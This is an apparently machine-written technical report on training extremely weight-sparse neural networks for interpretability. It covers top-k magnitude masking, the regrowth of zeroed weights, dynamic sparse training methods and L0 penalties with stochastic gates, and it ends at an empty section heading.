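# Training neural networks with extreme weight sparsity: optimization and hardware obstacles

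## What weight sparsity is and why interpretability researchers train for it

A neural network's weights are numbers, learned during training, that set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. In an ordinary network, nearly all of them are nonzero. Weight-sparse training holds most of them at exactly zero while the network learns. Researchers who train extremely sparse networks, in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero, usually do so for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. They want networks whose connections a person can trace by hand.

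### Definitions

A layer of a network stores its weights in a weight matrix $W$. If the layer receives the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then neuron $i$ computes the weighted sum

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

and usually passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Row $i$ of the matrix lists every connection into neuron $i$, and a zero at $W_{ij}$ means that input $j$ has no direct effect on that neuron. The number of nonzero weights in the row is the neuron's fan-in.

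The L0 norm of a matrix, $\lVert W \rVert_0$, is the number of its nonzero entries. Density is that number divided by the total number of entries, and sparsity is one minus density. A mask is a matrix with the same shape as $W$ that has ones where weights are active and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $W$ by the mask entry by entry gives the sparse matrix that the layer uses.

Papers quote these figures differently. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses "sub-1% sparsity" for matrices in which fewer than one weight in a hundred is nonzero, while *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a model from Gao's team as about 99% sparse. Both phrases refer to densities of roughly 0.01 or less.

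In a dense network, a neuron that reads 2,048 channels has 2,048 incoming weights, where a channel is one coordinate of the vector that passes from layer to layer. At a density of 1/1000, the neuron keeps about two weights on average, and a square matrix of that width keeps about 4,200 of its 4,194,304 entries. In practice, training runs tend to set a minimum number of nonzero weights per neuron. Gao and colleagues avoid zeroing a weight if that would leave a neuron with fewer than four nonzero values, since a neuron with almost no connections easily stops contributing anything.

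### Other kinds of sparsity

Activation sparsity means that few neurons have nonzero outputs on a given input, and a network can have it while keeping a full set of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer's feed-forward block may be active at once. Its neurons were much easier to label than those of a dense model with the same loss, and a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's prediction on a single prompt. Activation sparsity alone therefore makes a network somewhat easier to interpret, but each neuron in this model still has a weight for each of the 256 channels it reads.

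*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post from the team behind the OpenAI experiments, adds a third notion, circuit sparsity, which means that most features of a model have no connection to most other features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "inside a quotation". Weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity if we treat individual neurons and channels as the features. Other methods aim at circuit sparsity with less compute, but a zero in the weight matrix leaves no doubt that the connection is absent.

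Mixture-of-experts models have dense weights, although people often call these models sparse. Such a model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them, but almost every weight within each expert is nonzero.

Pruning zeroes weights in a model that has already finished training. People usually prune to save memory and, with suitable hardware or software, to speed up inference (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*, 2026). Pruning does not obviously make a model easier to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared pruned and unpruned versions of an image classifier and found that, at matched fidelity, the pruned versions needed slightly larger circuits, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes. The models in that work include some with densities of 0.3 and 0.1, at least a hundred times denser than 1/1000,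 so the result is weak evidence about the extreme regime. It does suggest that pruning after training is a poor substitute for training under a sparsity constraint.

### Why few connections might help

Neurons in ordinary language models tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a dense network approximates a much larger, sparser one by packing its computations into too few neurons, so that each concept is spread across many neurons that also help represent other concepts.

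This packing has almost no downside in a fully connected network, because a neuron that needs a concept spread over fifty channels can read all fifty. If each neuron has only four incoming weights, none can do this. The network then does better by putting the concept into one channel, which a neuron can read with a single weight. Sparsity therefore favors keeping each concept in one channel but doesn't guarantee it. Gao and colleagues report that concepts in their more complex circuits are still spread over several nodes, although much less than in dense models.

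The main alternative is to leave the model dense and translate its activations after training. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, are small auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Gao and colleagues object that circuits built this way hide complicated computations inside the translation, so a circuit that looks simple may partly reflect the researcher's choice of abstraction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, questions whether the translation is necessary, because it finds that the neurons of ordinary language models are already as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide. If this holds widely, there is less reason to retrain models from scratch with sparse weights. Some reason would remain, because a neuron in a dense model still has thousands of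 connections even when only a few of them matter for the behaviour under study.

People also disagree about how much understanding to aim for. *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, an essay from the circuit-sparsity team, argues for understanding small models completely so that recurring patterns in them can guide work on larger ones. One reader commented that no human can hold in mind all the detail a capable model contains, so "full understanding" is the wrong target. Extreme weight sparsity makes most sense to people who want complete understanding and will accept a weak model if they can understand it.

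### The OpenAI experiments

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI released the main experiments in November 2025, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2026. OpenAI's summary, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes the central idea as using a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections.

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early transformer language model. Most have 8 layers and 2,048 channels and process at most 256 tokens at a time. They were trained on about 35 billion tokens of Python code, which OpenAI generated with larger models and partly restricted to simple, repetitive idioms. The sparsity constraint covers all weights and biases, including the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. After every update, the training code sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero.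 In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The only deliberate exception is a dense table of which token tends to follow which. Its meaning is obvious, and it stores these statistics so that the sparse weights don't have to encode them. A milder constraint on activations leaves about one in four nonzero.

The team then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the circuit with the fewest nodes that still reached a chosen task loss. A circuit consists of nodes (individual neurons and channels) and edges (the nonzero weights between them). The search deletes a node by freezing it at its average activation over the training data, which is called mean ablation. The paper calls this step pruning too, but here nodes are removed to study the model,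 not to reduce the compute needed to run it.

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with comparable pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Matching the loss matters, since a weaker model might have smaller circuits merely because it does less.

The quote-closing circuit, for example, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quote of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. Ten layers later, an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, uses the detector's output to find the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's four central components have 41 edges in total, including those outside the circuit, so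 someone could plausibly follow them without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits are messier. The six channels that count nested brackets have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network.

Lowering the density at a fixed total size makes circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both circuit size and model performance, but Gao and colleagues could not preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the size limit and the extra compute as open problems.

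### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it does the task the way the whole model does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 replication by Jacob Drori, gives reasons to doubt that sparse models' circuits are faithful. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories, at densities from 1/64 to 1/500, and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. They did on two tasks, but on a third the advantage was smaller and one sparse model had no advantage.

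Closer inspection showed that the circuits could misrepresent the full model. Drori tested the search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason to expect one in the model. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. In other cases, a node represented different things in the full model and the circuit, or the circuit spread its attention evenly over the sentence while the full model attended to the name.

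Perhaps the most worrying result came from sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. During the search the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by picking the gender opposite to the second name's. The full model does not rely on this shortcut, since it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and of the 77 circuits that met the target loss, many scored close to zero on same-gender sentences.

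Drori blames the search and explicitly draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. That seems right to me given the evidence. Some of the problem may also come from Drori's choice to set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation but perhaps less faithful ones. Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is an imperfect test too. However, they used their account of the bracket-counting circuit to predict that very long lists would confuse the model, and the complete model did fail in that way, which would be hard to explain if the circuit were an artefact of the search.

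The 16-fold figure is harder to judge. The same search produced the circuits for both kinds of model, so the search's flaws may partly cancel in the ratio, but confirming this would require repeating the comparison with a better search. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the problem by testing individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for the contexts in which the removal mattered, and checked the rule on fresh text. About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed in an OpenAI sparse model and about 10% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to interpret, though most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still fail the test.

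### How a network learns, and what sparsity disturbs

Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the network predicts some text, the loss measures the error, and the training program computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The simplest rule moves every weight slightly against its gradient, $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the move.

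Gradients from a single batch of text are noisy, and their typical size differs a lot from weight to weight. The Adam optimizer deals with both problems by storing two running averages for every weight, the Adam moments:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

It then updates the weight by $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, leaving aside a small correction for the first steps. The average $m$ smooths out noise. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ evens out the step sizes, so a weight whose gradients are usually small still moves, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. Gao and colleagues use AdamW, a variant that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They set $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, so $m$ averages over roughly the last ten steps and $v$ over roughly the last twenty.

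Extreme sparsity creates problems for both optimization and hardware. Training has to choose which few connections should exist as well as their values, and a poor early choice can leave neurons dead or make the loss rise. A modern GPU gets most of its arithmetic speed from tensor cores, which multiply small dense blocks of numbers and cannot skip zeros scattered through a matrix. Many of the values stored during training also remain dense. In the OpenAI setup, Adam still keeps about 8.4 million moments for a square matrix with 4,200 nonzero weights.

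## Keeping only the largest weights after each training step

Top-k magnitude masking adds one operation to ordinary training. After every update, Gao and colleagues set all but the $k$ weights of largest magnitude to zero. Choosing $k$ in advance fixes the density exactly.

### The training step

For each batch of text, the training program does four things.

1. It runs the model with its current sparse weights, measures the loss, and computes a gradient for every entry of every weight matrix, including the entries that are zero.
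2. It scales the gradients down if their root-mean-square is above 1.
3. It updates both Adam moments and takes an AdamW step on every entry. Most of the zeros turn into small nonzero numbers, so the matrix is briefly dense.
4. In each matrix, it finds the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to exactly zero.

It may seem odd to compute a gradient for a connection that doesn't exist. But the gradient describes what would happen if the weight changed, and this doesn't depend on the weight being nonzero. Since neuron $i$ computes $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, the chain rule gives

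$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,x_j,$$

where $L$ is the loss. The right-hand side is large whenever input $j$ is active and the loss is sensitive to neuron $i$, whether or not the two are connected. The masking step also leaves the Adam moments alone, so Adam keeps averaging gradients for absent connections.

Every matrix has the same density, which starts at 1 and falls during the first part of training. An alternative is to rank all the model's weights in one list. Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Top-KAST* that at high sparsity this can set entire layers to zero, because typical weight sizes differ between layers. The minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron slightly changes step 4. Gao and colleagues report that this minimum makes the loss worse, and they are unsure whether they would use it again.

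### Masking as a projection

Let $U$ be the dense matrix that the AdamW step produces. Masking replaces it with the solution of

$$\min_V \sum_{i,j} (V_{ij}-U_{ij})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert V \rVert_0 \le k.$$

Masking is the Euclidean projection onto the set of matrices with at most $k$ nonzero entries, meaning that it finds the nearest such matrix $V$ to $U$. For any choice of $k$ positions where $V$ may be nonzero, the closest $V$ copies $U$ at those positions, and the squared error is the sum of $U_{ij}^2$ over all the others. That sum is smallest when the $k$ positions hold the entries of $U$ with the largest magnitudes.

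Alternating gradient steps with this projection is called iterative hard thresholding. *Maximal Sparsity with Deep Networks?* (2016) credits it to Blumensath and Davies in 2009, who used it to find a vector with few nonzero entries from linear measurements. *Training Skinny Deep Neural Networks with Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods* (2016) applied it to deep networks, but alternated the thresholding with phases of ordinary training.

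The method provably finds the right vector in some linear problems. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) extends such a guarantee to a neural network, in a setting where a hidden sparse network generated the data from Gaussian inputs and the task is to recover its weights. This is weak reassurance for language models, because training data such as Python code isn't Gaussian and nobody knows whether a sparse network of the chosen size could have generated anything like it. Standard convergence results for projected gradient descent don't apply either, because they assume convexity and the set of $k$-sparse matrices isn't convex. For example, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have one nonzero entry each, but their midpoint has two.

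Adam creates a further mismatch. Leaving weight decay aside, an Adam step minimizes a local model of the loss in which moving weight $i$ by $\Delta_i$ adds a penalty of $(\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon)\,\Delta_i^2/2\eta$. If we add the sparsity constraint to this model, the entries to keep are those with the largest $(\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon)\,U_i^2$, not the largest $|U_i|$. The Euclidean rule therefore ignores the information in $v_i$ about which weights the loss is sensitive to. How much this matters depends on $\epsilon$, which Gao and colleagues set to 0.1 instead of the usual default of $10^{-8}$. If typical gradients are much smaller than 0.1, the extra factor is nearly the same for every weight and the two rankings almost agree.

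### A worked example

Take a matrix with six weights and $k=2$. The updates below are invented.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | $w_5$ | $w_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First update | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Before masking | 0.48 | −0.24 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| After masking | 0.48 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second update | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
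| Before masking | 0.46 | −0.19 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| After masking | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The mask doesn't change in the first step because keeping $w_1$ and $w_2$ discards entries whose squares sum to 0.051, whereas keeping $w_1$ and $w_4$ would make that sum 0.069. In the second step, $w_4$ receives the same update as before, but $w_2$ has shrunk, so $w_4$ replaces it in the mask.

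The swap changes the network's behavior abruptly, because the new connection jumps from zero to −0.20 while the old one drops from −0.19 to zero. This is one possible source of instability. The value of $w_4$ also stayed at zero after the first step, because the program discarded the update of −0.20. If the program had stored it, $w_4$ would have been −0.40 after the second step.

### When a zeroed weight can return

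The example suggests a general condition. A zeroed weight starts each step from zero, and weight decay has no effect on it, so its value before masking is just its Adam update. Let $\tau$ be the $k$-th largest magnitude among the other entries of the matrix after the update. The weight returns if and only if

$$\eta\,\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} > \tau.$$

The left side is bounded because $m$ and $v$ are computed from the same gradients. With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that $|m|/\sqrt{v}$ cannot exceed about 1.17 after the first steps of training. If $\tau$ is larger than $1.17\,\eta$, no zeroed weight in the matrix can return, however much it would reduce the loss. Zeroed weights can return only once the smallest active weights have shrunk to roughly the size of a single step.

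The large $\epsilon$ makes the condition stricter for small gradients. Even if an absent connection has a gradient of 0.01 on every batch, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both 0.01, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the update is $0.01/0.11$, or about 0.09, times the learning rate. The moments carry over between steps, which keeps each update from being even smaller, but the updates never add up because masking resets the weight every time. An active weight with the same gradient would move a hundred times as far in a hundred steps.

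The learning rate therefore controls which connections exist as well as how fast their weights change. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need larger learning rates, so they increase the rate as the density falls. Sparser models may need larger rates partly because these make regrowth easier. As the learning rate decays towards the end of training, the ceiling falls with it and the mask tends to stop changing.

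Masking also discards most of each optimizer update. If all entries received updates of the same size, then at a density of 1/1000 the mask would remove 99.9% of them, and the remaining step would have about 3% of its original length. The actual length depends on how gradients are distributed.

*Iterative Soft Shrinkage Learning for Efficient Image Super-Resolution* (2023) similarly criticizes hard thresholding because the resulting connections depend heavily on how weight magnitudes compare with gradients. Its method shrinks unimportant weights instead of zeroing them outright. Gao and colleagues also say that their method probably doesn't explore different masks as efficiently as it could, and the regrowth condition is a concrete reason to believe them.

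### Other ways to bring connections back

Earlier researchers faced the same problem in dynamic sparse training, which keeps the network sparse while periodically dropping some connections and growing others. Three of their methods (SET, RigL and Top-KAST) drop weights by magnitude but differ in how an absent connection can return.

Sparse evolutionary training (SET), described by Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2018) in *Scalable training of artificial neural networks with adaptive sparse connectivity*, starts from a random sparse network. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, it removes the 30% of weights closest to zero and adds the same number of new connections at random. Its most striking result was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A plain feed-forward network at a density of about 0.014 classified 74.8% of test images correctly, compared with 68.7%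 for the fully connected version and 62.2% for a sparse network with a fixed random mask. The dense baseline was not very strong, since the best network of this type in the literature had reached 78.6%. The comparison with the fixed mask is more informative, and it suggests that letting connections move improves accuracy considerably, even when new ones are chosen at random.

RigL, introduced in *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019), uses gradients to choose which connections to add, instead of choosing them at random. Every 100 steps, it drops a fraction of the smallest-magnitude active weights, computes the dense gradient once, and activates the same number of absent connections with the largest gradients. The fraction starts at 30% and declines, and the mask stops changing about three-quarters of the way through training. New connections start at zero, so adding them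 doesn't immediately change the network's output.

The main test was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The dense network reached 76.8% accuracy. At a density of 0.1 and with the same number of training steps, RigL reached 72.0%, SET 69.6%, and a fixed random mask 65.8%. A smaller dense network with about as many weights reached 68.9%, so the sparse networks beat it only when their masks could change. Training RigL five times as long raised its accuracy to 75.7%. At a density of 0.035, also with longer training and with more of the connections assigned to small layers, it reached 72.75%. RigL did worse than gradually pruning a dense model at predicting text one character at a time.

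Gao and colleagues describe RigL as similar to their method, with a slightly different rule for dropping weights. The difference in how connections regrow seems more important. RigL activates a fixed number of connections at each update, no matter how strong the existing ones are, and each new connection then has 100 steps to grow before the next removals. Under top-k masking, a new connection must exceed the threshold in one step or start again from zero.

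In Top-KAST, by contrast, Jayakumar and colleagues store all the weights but run the network with only the largest ones in each layer. They compute gradients for these active weights and for a second group with the next largest magnitudes, then update the stored values. An inactive weight in the second group can thus accumulate many small updates until it is large enough to become active. Weights outside both groups are not updated. In one run at a density of 0.2, only about 5% of the weights that began outside both groups ever became active, mostly early in training.

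This design is biased towards keeping the initial mask, because active weights receive updates and most inactive ones don't. Jayakumar and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the size of every weight that receives updates, which lowers the size the remaining weights need to become active. The penalty is heavier for the inactive weights that receive updates than for the active ones, to stop weights of nearly equal size from repeatedly switching on and off.

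In an ImageNet experiment at a density of 0.1, accuracy was 74.65% when inactive weights were updated throughout all 32,000 steps. Stopping these updates halfway lowered accuracy by only half a point, but omitting them from the start lowered it to 68.26%. This isn't quite a test of Gao and colleagues' method, which updates inactive weights but discards those updates immediately. Still, it suggests that the search for good connections happens mostly in the first half of training, and that suppressing it lowers accuracy considerably.

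At densities of 0.02 and 0.01 on ImageNet, Top-KAST outperformed RigL. Its language-modelling results show how quickly the cost of sparsity can grow. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, a dense transformer had a perplexity of 18.3, where lower is better. With gradients for twice as many weights as were active, perplexity was 21.3 at a density of 0.2, and the gap widened at lower densities:

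| Density | Density of gradients | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 21.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 25.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 32.2 |

The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it stores for an inactive weight | What brings the weight back | When the mask can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k magnitude masking | Adam moments, but no value | One update larger than the threshold $\tau$ | Every step |
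| SET | Nothing | Random choice | After each epoch |
| RigL | Nothing | One of the largest gradients at an update | Every 100 steps, until about three-quarters of training |
| Top-KAST | Its last value | A stored value larger than the threshold | Every step, or every 100 steps with similar results |

Top-k masking updates the mask most often but may still change it very little, so the last column does not measure how freely the mask can change.

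### Dynamic sparse training in 2025 and 2026

Most of this work dealt with image classifiers, and dynamic sparse training has been slow to reach large language models. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, still call its use there underexplored. They trained models with the LLaMA design, a common transformer architecture, and found that both SET and RigL made the loss jump after each mask update. Their method, SMET, limits how much regrown weights change in their first updates and raises the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the density. By default it regrows connections at random, as SET did, which suggests that choosing new connections cleverly may matter less than keeping their first updates small.

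*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), which uses SMET's treatment of newly selected weights to fine-tune pruned language models, reports that SMET covers models from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. *BARTER* (2026) proposes a form of dynamic sparse training that uses standard dense kernels, the routines chips use to multiply ordinary matrices. Much of the field's recent evidence comes from far denser networks than the ones in this report. Xiao and colleagues' main comparison with SET and RigL used a density of 0.25, 250 times that of Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The older results above stop at a density of about 0.01. A ranking of methods at those densities may not hold at 0.001, where a neuron may have only a handful of connections and one bad swap can remove much of its input.

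*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) defines dynamic sparse training as starting from a random sparse network and staying sparse, whereas dense-to-sparse methods take their first connections from a dense network. Top-k magnitude masking with a falling density is a dense-to-sparse method, even though its mask can keep changing after the density reaches its target. Researchers in dynamic sparse training mostly want to save memory and computation, so they avoid dense gradients where they can. Gao and colleagues accepted the extra memory and computation that dense gradients require because they wanted interpretable models.

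### Whether magnitude measures importance

All four methods assume that small weights matter least. This cannot be true in general, because a weight's effect depends on the numbers it multiplies and on what later layers do with the result.

In networks with ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a weight's size is not a reliable guide to its importance. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) explains that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number $s$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $s$ leaves the network's function unchanged. Suppose neuron A has an incoming weight of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 5, while neuron B has 0.4 and 0.5. For a positive input $x$, A contributes $0.5x$ to the output and B contributes $0.2x$. If only one incoming weight can be kept, the magnitude rule keeps B's and deletes A's, even though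 A contributes more to the output. Rescaling A with $s=10$ changes its weights to 1 and 0.5. The network still computes the same function, but the rule now keeps A's weight and deletes B's.

This also happens in real networks when they are rescaled. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) applied random rescalings to trained networks before pruning them by magnitude. The pruning selected different weights, and accuracy fell sharply. The experiment shows that magnitude isn't a property of the function a network computes, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary training, which doesn't rescale neurons at random. Weight decay works against lopsided scales, since for a fixed product $ab$ the sum $a^2+b^2$ is smallest when $a$ and $b$ have equal size. Gao and colleagues' models also use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU for which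 the symmetry is only approximate. Even so, a weight of 0.1 on a channel with large activations can easily matter more than a weight of 0.5 on a channel that is almost always near zero.

The theoretical argument for keeping the largest weights is modest. Jayakumar and colleagues expand the network's output around the dense weights $\theta$ and note that every error term grows with the difference between $\theta$ and its masked version. They argue that, without further information about the derivatives, the best choice is to minimize that difference, which keeping the largest weights does. But this limits how large the error could be and doesn't minimize the actual error. A training program also has some information about the derivatives, since it has just computed the gradient.

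The empirical argument is stronger. When Mocanu and colleagues removed random connections instead of the smallest ones, accuracy fell dramatically. When they removed the largest, the network performed no better than chance. These controls show that magnitude is very informative, but not that it is the best available measure. Evci and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Gale and colleagues in which magnitude pruning and two more elaborate methods achieved about the same accuracy at a given sparsity, on both ResNet-50 and transformers.

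Ranking weights by magnitude also takes very little computation. It needs no extra data, second derivatives or additional pass through the network, which matters when the program has to rank millions of weights after every step. With repeated masking, the remaining weights can compensate for a bad deletion within a few steps, although the deleted weight itself may never meet the condition for being restored.

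## Penalising the number of nonzero weights

Top-k masking fixes the number of nonzero weights in advance. The alternative is to put a price on each nonzero weight and let training decide how many are worth paying for. If $w$ contains all the model's weights and $L(w)$ is the loss, the objective becomes

$$\min_w\; L(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_0.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each nonzero weight, so a weight is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the loss by more than $\lambda$. Penalising the number of parameters is a much older idea than deep learning. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) points out that the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which statisticians use to weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters, correspond to particular choices of $\lambda$.

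Gradient descent can't minimize this objective directly. Moving a weight from 0.30 to 0.29 doesn't change the count, so the penalty has a derivative of zero there and never pushes the weight towards zero. At exactly zero, the count jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. Trying every mask is also infeasible, since $n$ weights have $2^n$ possible masks.

### What the L1 penalty does instead

The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$, which pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force. Suppose that the loss depends on one weight as $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$, so that $a$ is its best value without a penalty. Minimizing the loss plus each penalty gives

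$$w_{\text{L1}} = \operatorname{sign}(a)\max(|a|-\lambda,\,0), \qquad w_{\text{L0}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } |a|>\sqrt{2\lambda}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To remove every weight whose best value is below 0.6, the L1 penalty needs $\lambda=0.6$ and the L0 penalty needs $\lambda=0.18$. A weight whose best value is 1.0 then ends up at 0.4 under L1 but stays at 1.0 under L0. The L1 penalty subtracts 0.6 from every surviving weight, and a smaller $\lambda$ would shrink the survivors less but remove fewer weights. At a density of 1/1000, an L1 penalty strong enough to remove 99.9% of the weights will also badly distort the rest. Training the survivors further without the penalty can restore their sizes, but the distorted training has already determined which weights survive.

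The L0 formula shows that, in this simple model, the penalty and top-k masking both keep the largest weights. The penalty keeps every weight whose magnitude exceeds a fixed threshold, however many there are, whereas top-k masking adjusts the threshold to keep a fixed number of weights.

A model can sometimes lower its L1 penalty without removing any connections. In Gao and colleagues' transformers, each block first rescales its input vector to a standard size. Halving all the weights that write to that vector would therefore halve their contribution to the L1 penalty, but it would hardly change the model's output and would leave the L0 norm the same.

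Ordinary gradient training with an L1 penalty also tends not to produce exact zeros, because a step of finite size usually overshoots zero. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) reports a related failure in a character-level language model with 10.8 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The experiment used a group version of L1, which penalises the overall size of each group of weights. Direct optimization gave no sparse solutions at any tested value of $\lambda$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^2$, even with groups smaller than $10^{-5}$ counted as zero. The researchers had to prune the models by magnitude afterwards to get a sparse baseline.

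### Random gates

Louizos and colleagues make the L0 norm differentiable by turning each weight on and off at random during training. They write each weight as $w_j=\tilde w_j z_j$, where $\tilde w_j$ is a trainable number and $z_j$ is a gate. If the gate is 1 with probability $\pi_j$ and 0 otherwise, the expected number of active weights is $\sum_j \pi_j$, which is differentiable with respect to each $\pi_j$.

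The loss is harder to handle, because a sampled gate is either 0 or 1 and a small change in $\pi_j$ usually leaves the sample unchanged. Some gradient estimators work with such samples but are very noisy. The straight-through estimator ignores the step from 0 to 1 when computing gradients, which makes them biased. Louizos and colleagues instead sample each gate from what they call the hard concrete distribution, which allows values between 0 and 1 but still has a substantial chance of giving exactly 0 or exactly 1.

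Each gate has one trainable parameter $\phi$, and a training program samples the gate in four steps. Below, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function.

1. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $r=\log\frac{u}{1-u}$.
2. Compute $s=\sigma\big((r+\phi)/t\big)$, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. The temperature $t$ controls how strongly $s$ concentrates near the two ends.
3. Stretch the result to $\bar s = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma$, where $\gamma<0$ and $\zeta>1$.
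4. Clip it: $z=\min(1,\max(0,\bar s))$.

The standard settings are $t=2/3$, $\gamma=-0.1$ and $\zeta=1.1$. Stretching moves some of the gate's possible values below 0 and others above 1, and clipping sets these to exactly 0 and 1. Without the stretch, the gate would never be exactly zero.

The penalty needs the probability that a gate is nonzero, which has a closed form. *DPMA* (2026), which uses these gates to compress mixture-of-experts models, derives it by turning the event $z\neq 0$ into a condition on the noise $r$. The gate is nonzero when $\bar s>0$, which means $s>-\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$. Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides gives

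$$\frac{r+\phi}{t} > \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r > t\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}-\phi.$$

The noise $r$ follows the standard logistic distribution, for which the probability of exceeding $c$ is $\sigma(-c)$. The probability that gate $j$ is nonzero is therefore

$$p_j=\sigma\Big(\phi_j - t\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\Big),$$

or about $\sigma(\phi_j+1.60)$ with the standard settings. The expected L0 norm is $\sum_j p_j$, so training minimizes the expected loss plus $\lambda\sum_j p_j$. In practice it estimates the expected loss from one random draw of the gates per batch.

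For a fixed $u$, the gate changes smoothly with $\phi$ except where the clipping begins. The chain rule gives the gradient for $\phi_j$ as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\,\tilde w_j\,\frac{(\zeta-\gamma)\,s_j(1-s_j)}{t}\;+\;\lambda\,p_j(1-p_j)$$

when $\bar s_j$ is between 0 and 1. When clipping applies, the first term is zero and only the penalty remains. The gradient for $\tilde w_j$ is $z_j\,\partial L/\partial w_j$, which is also zero when the gate is closed.

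### One gate in numbers

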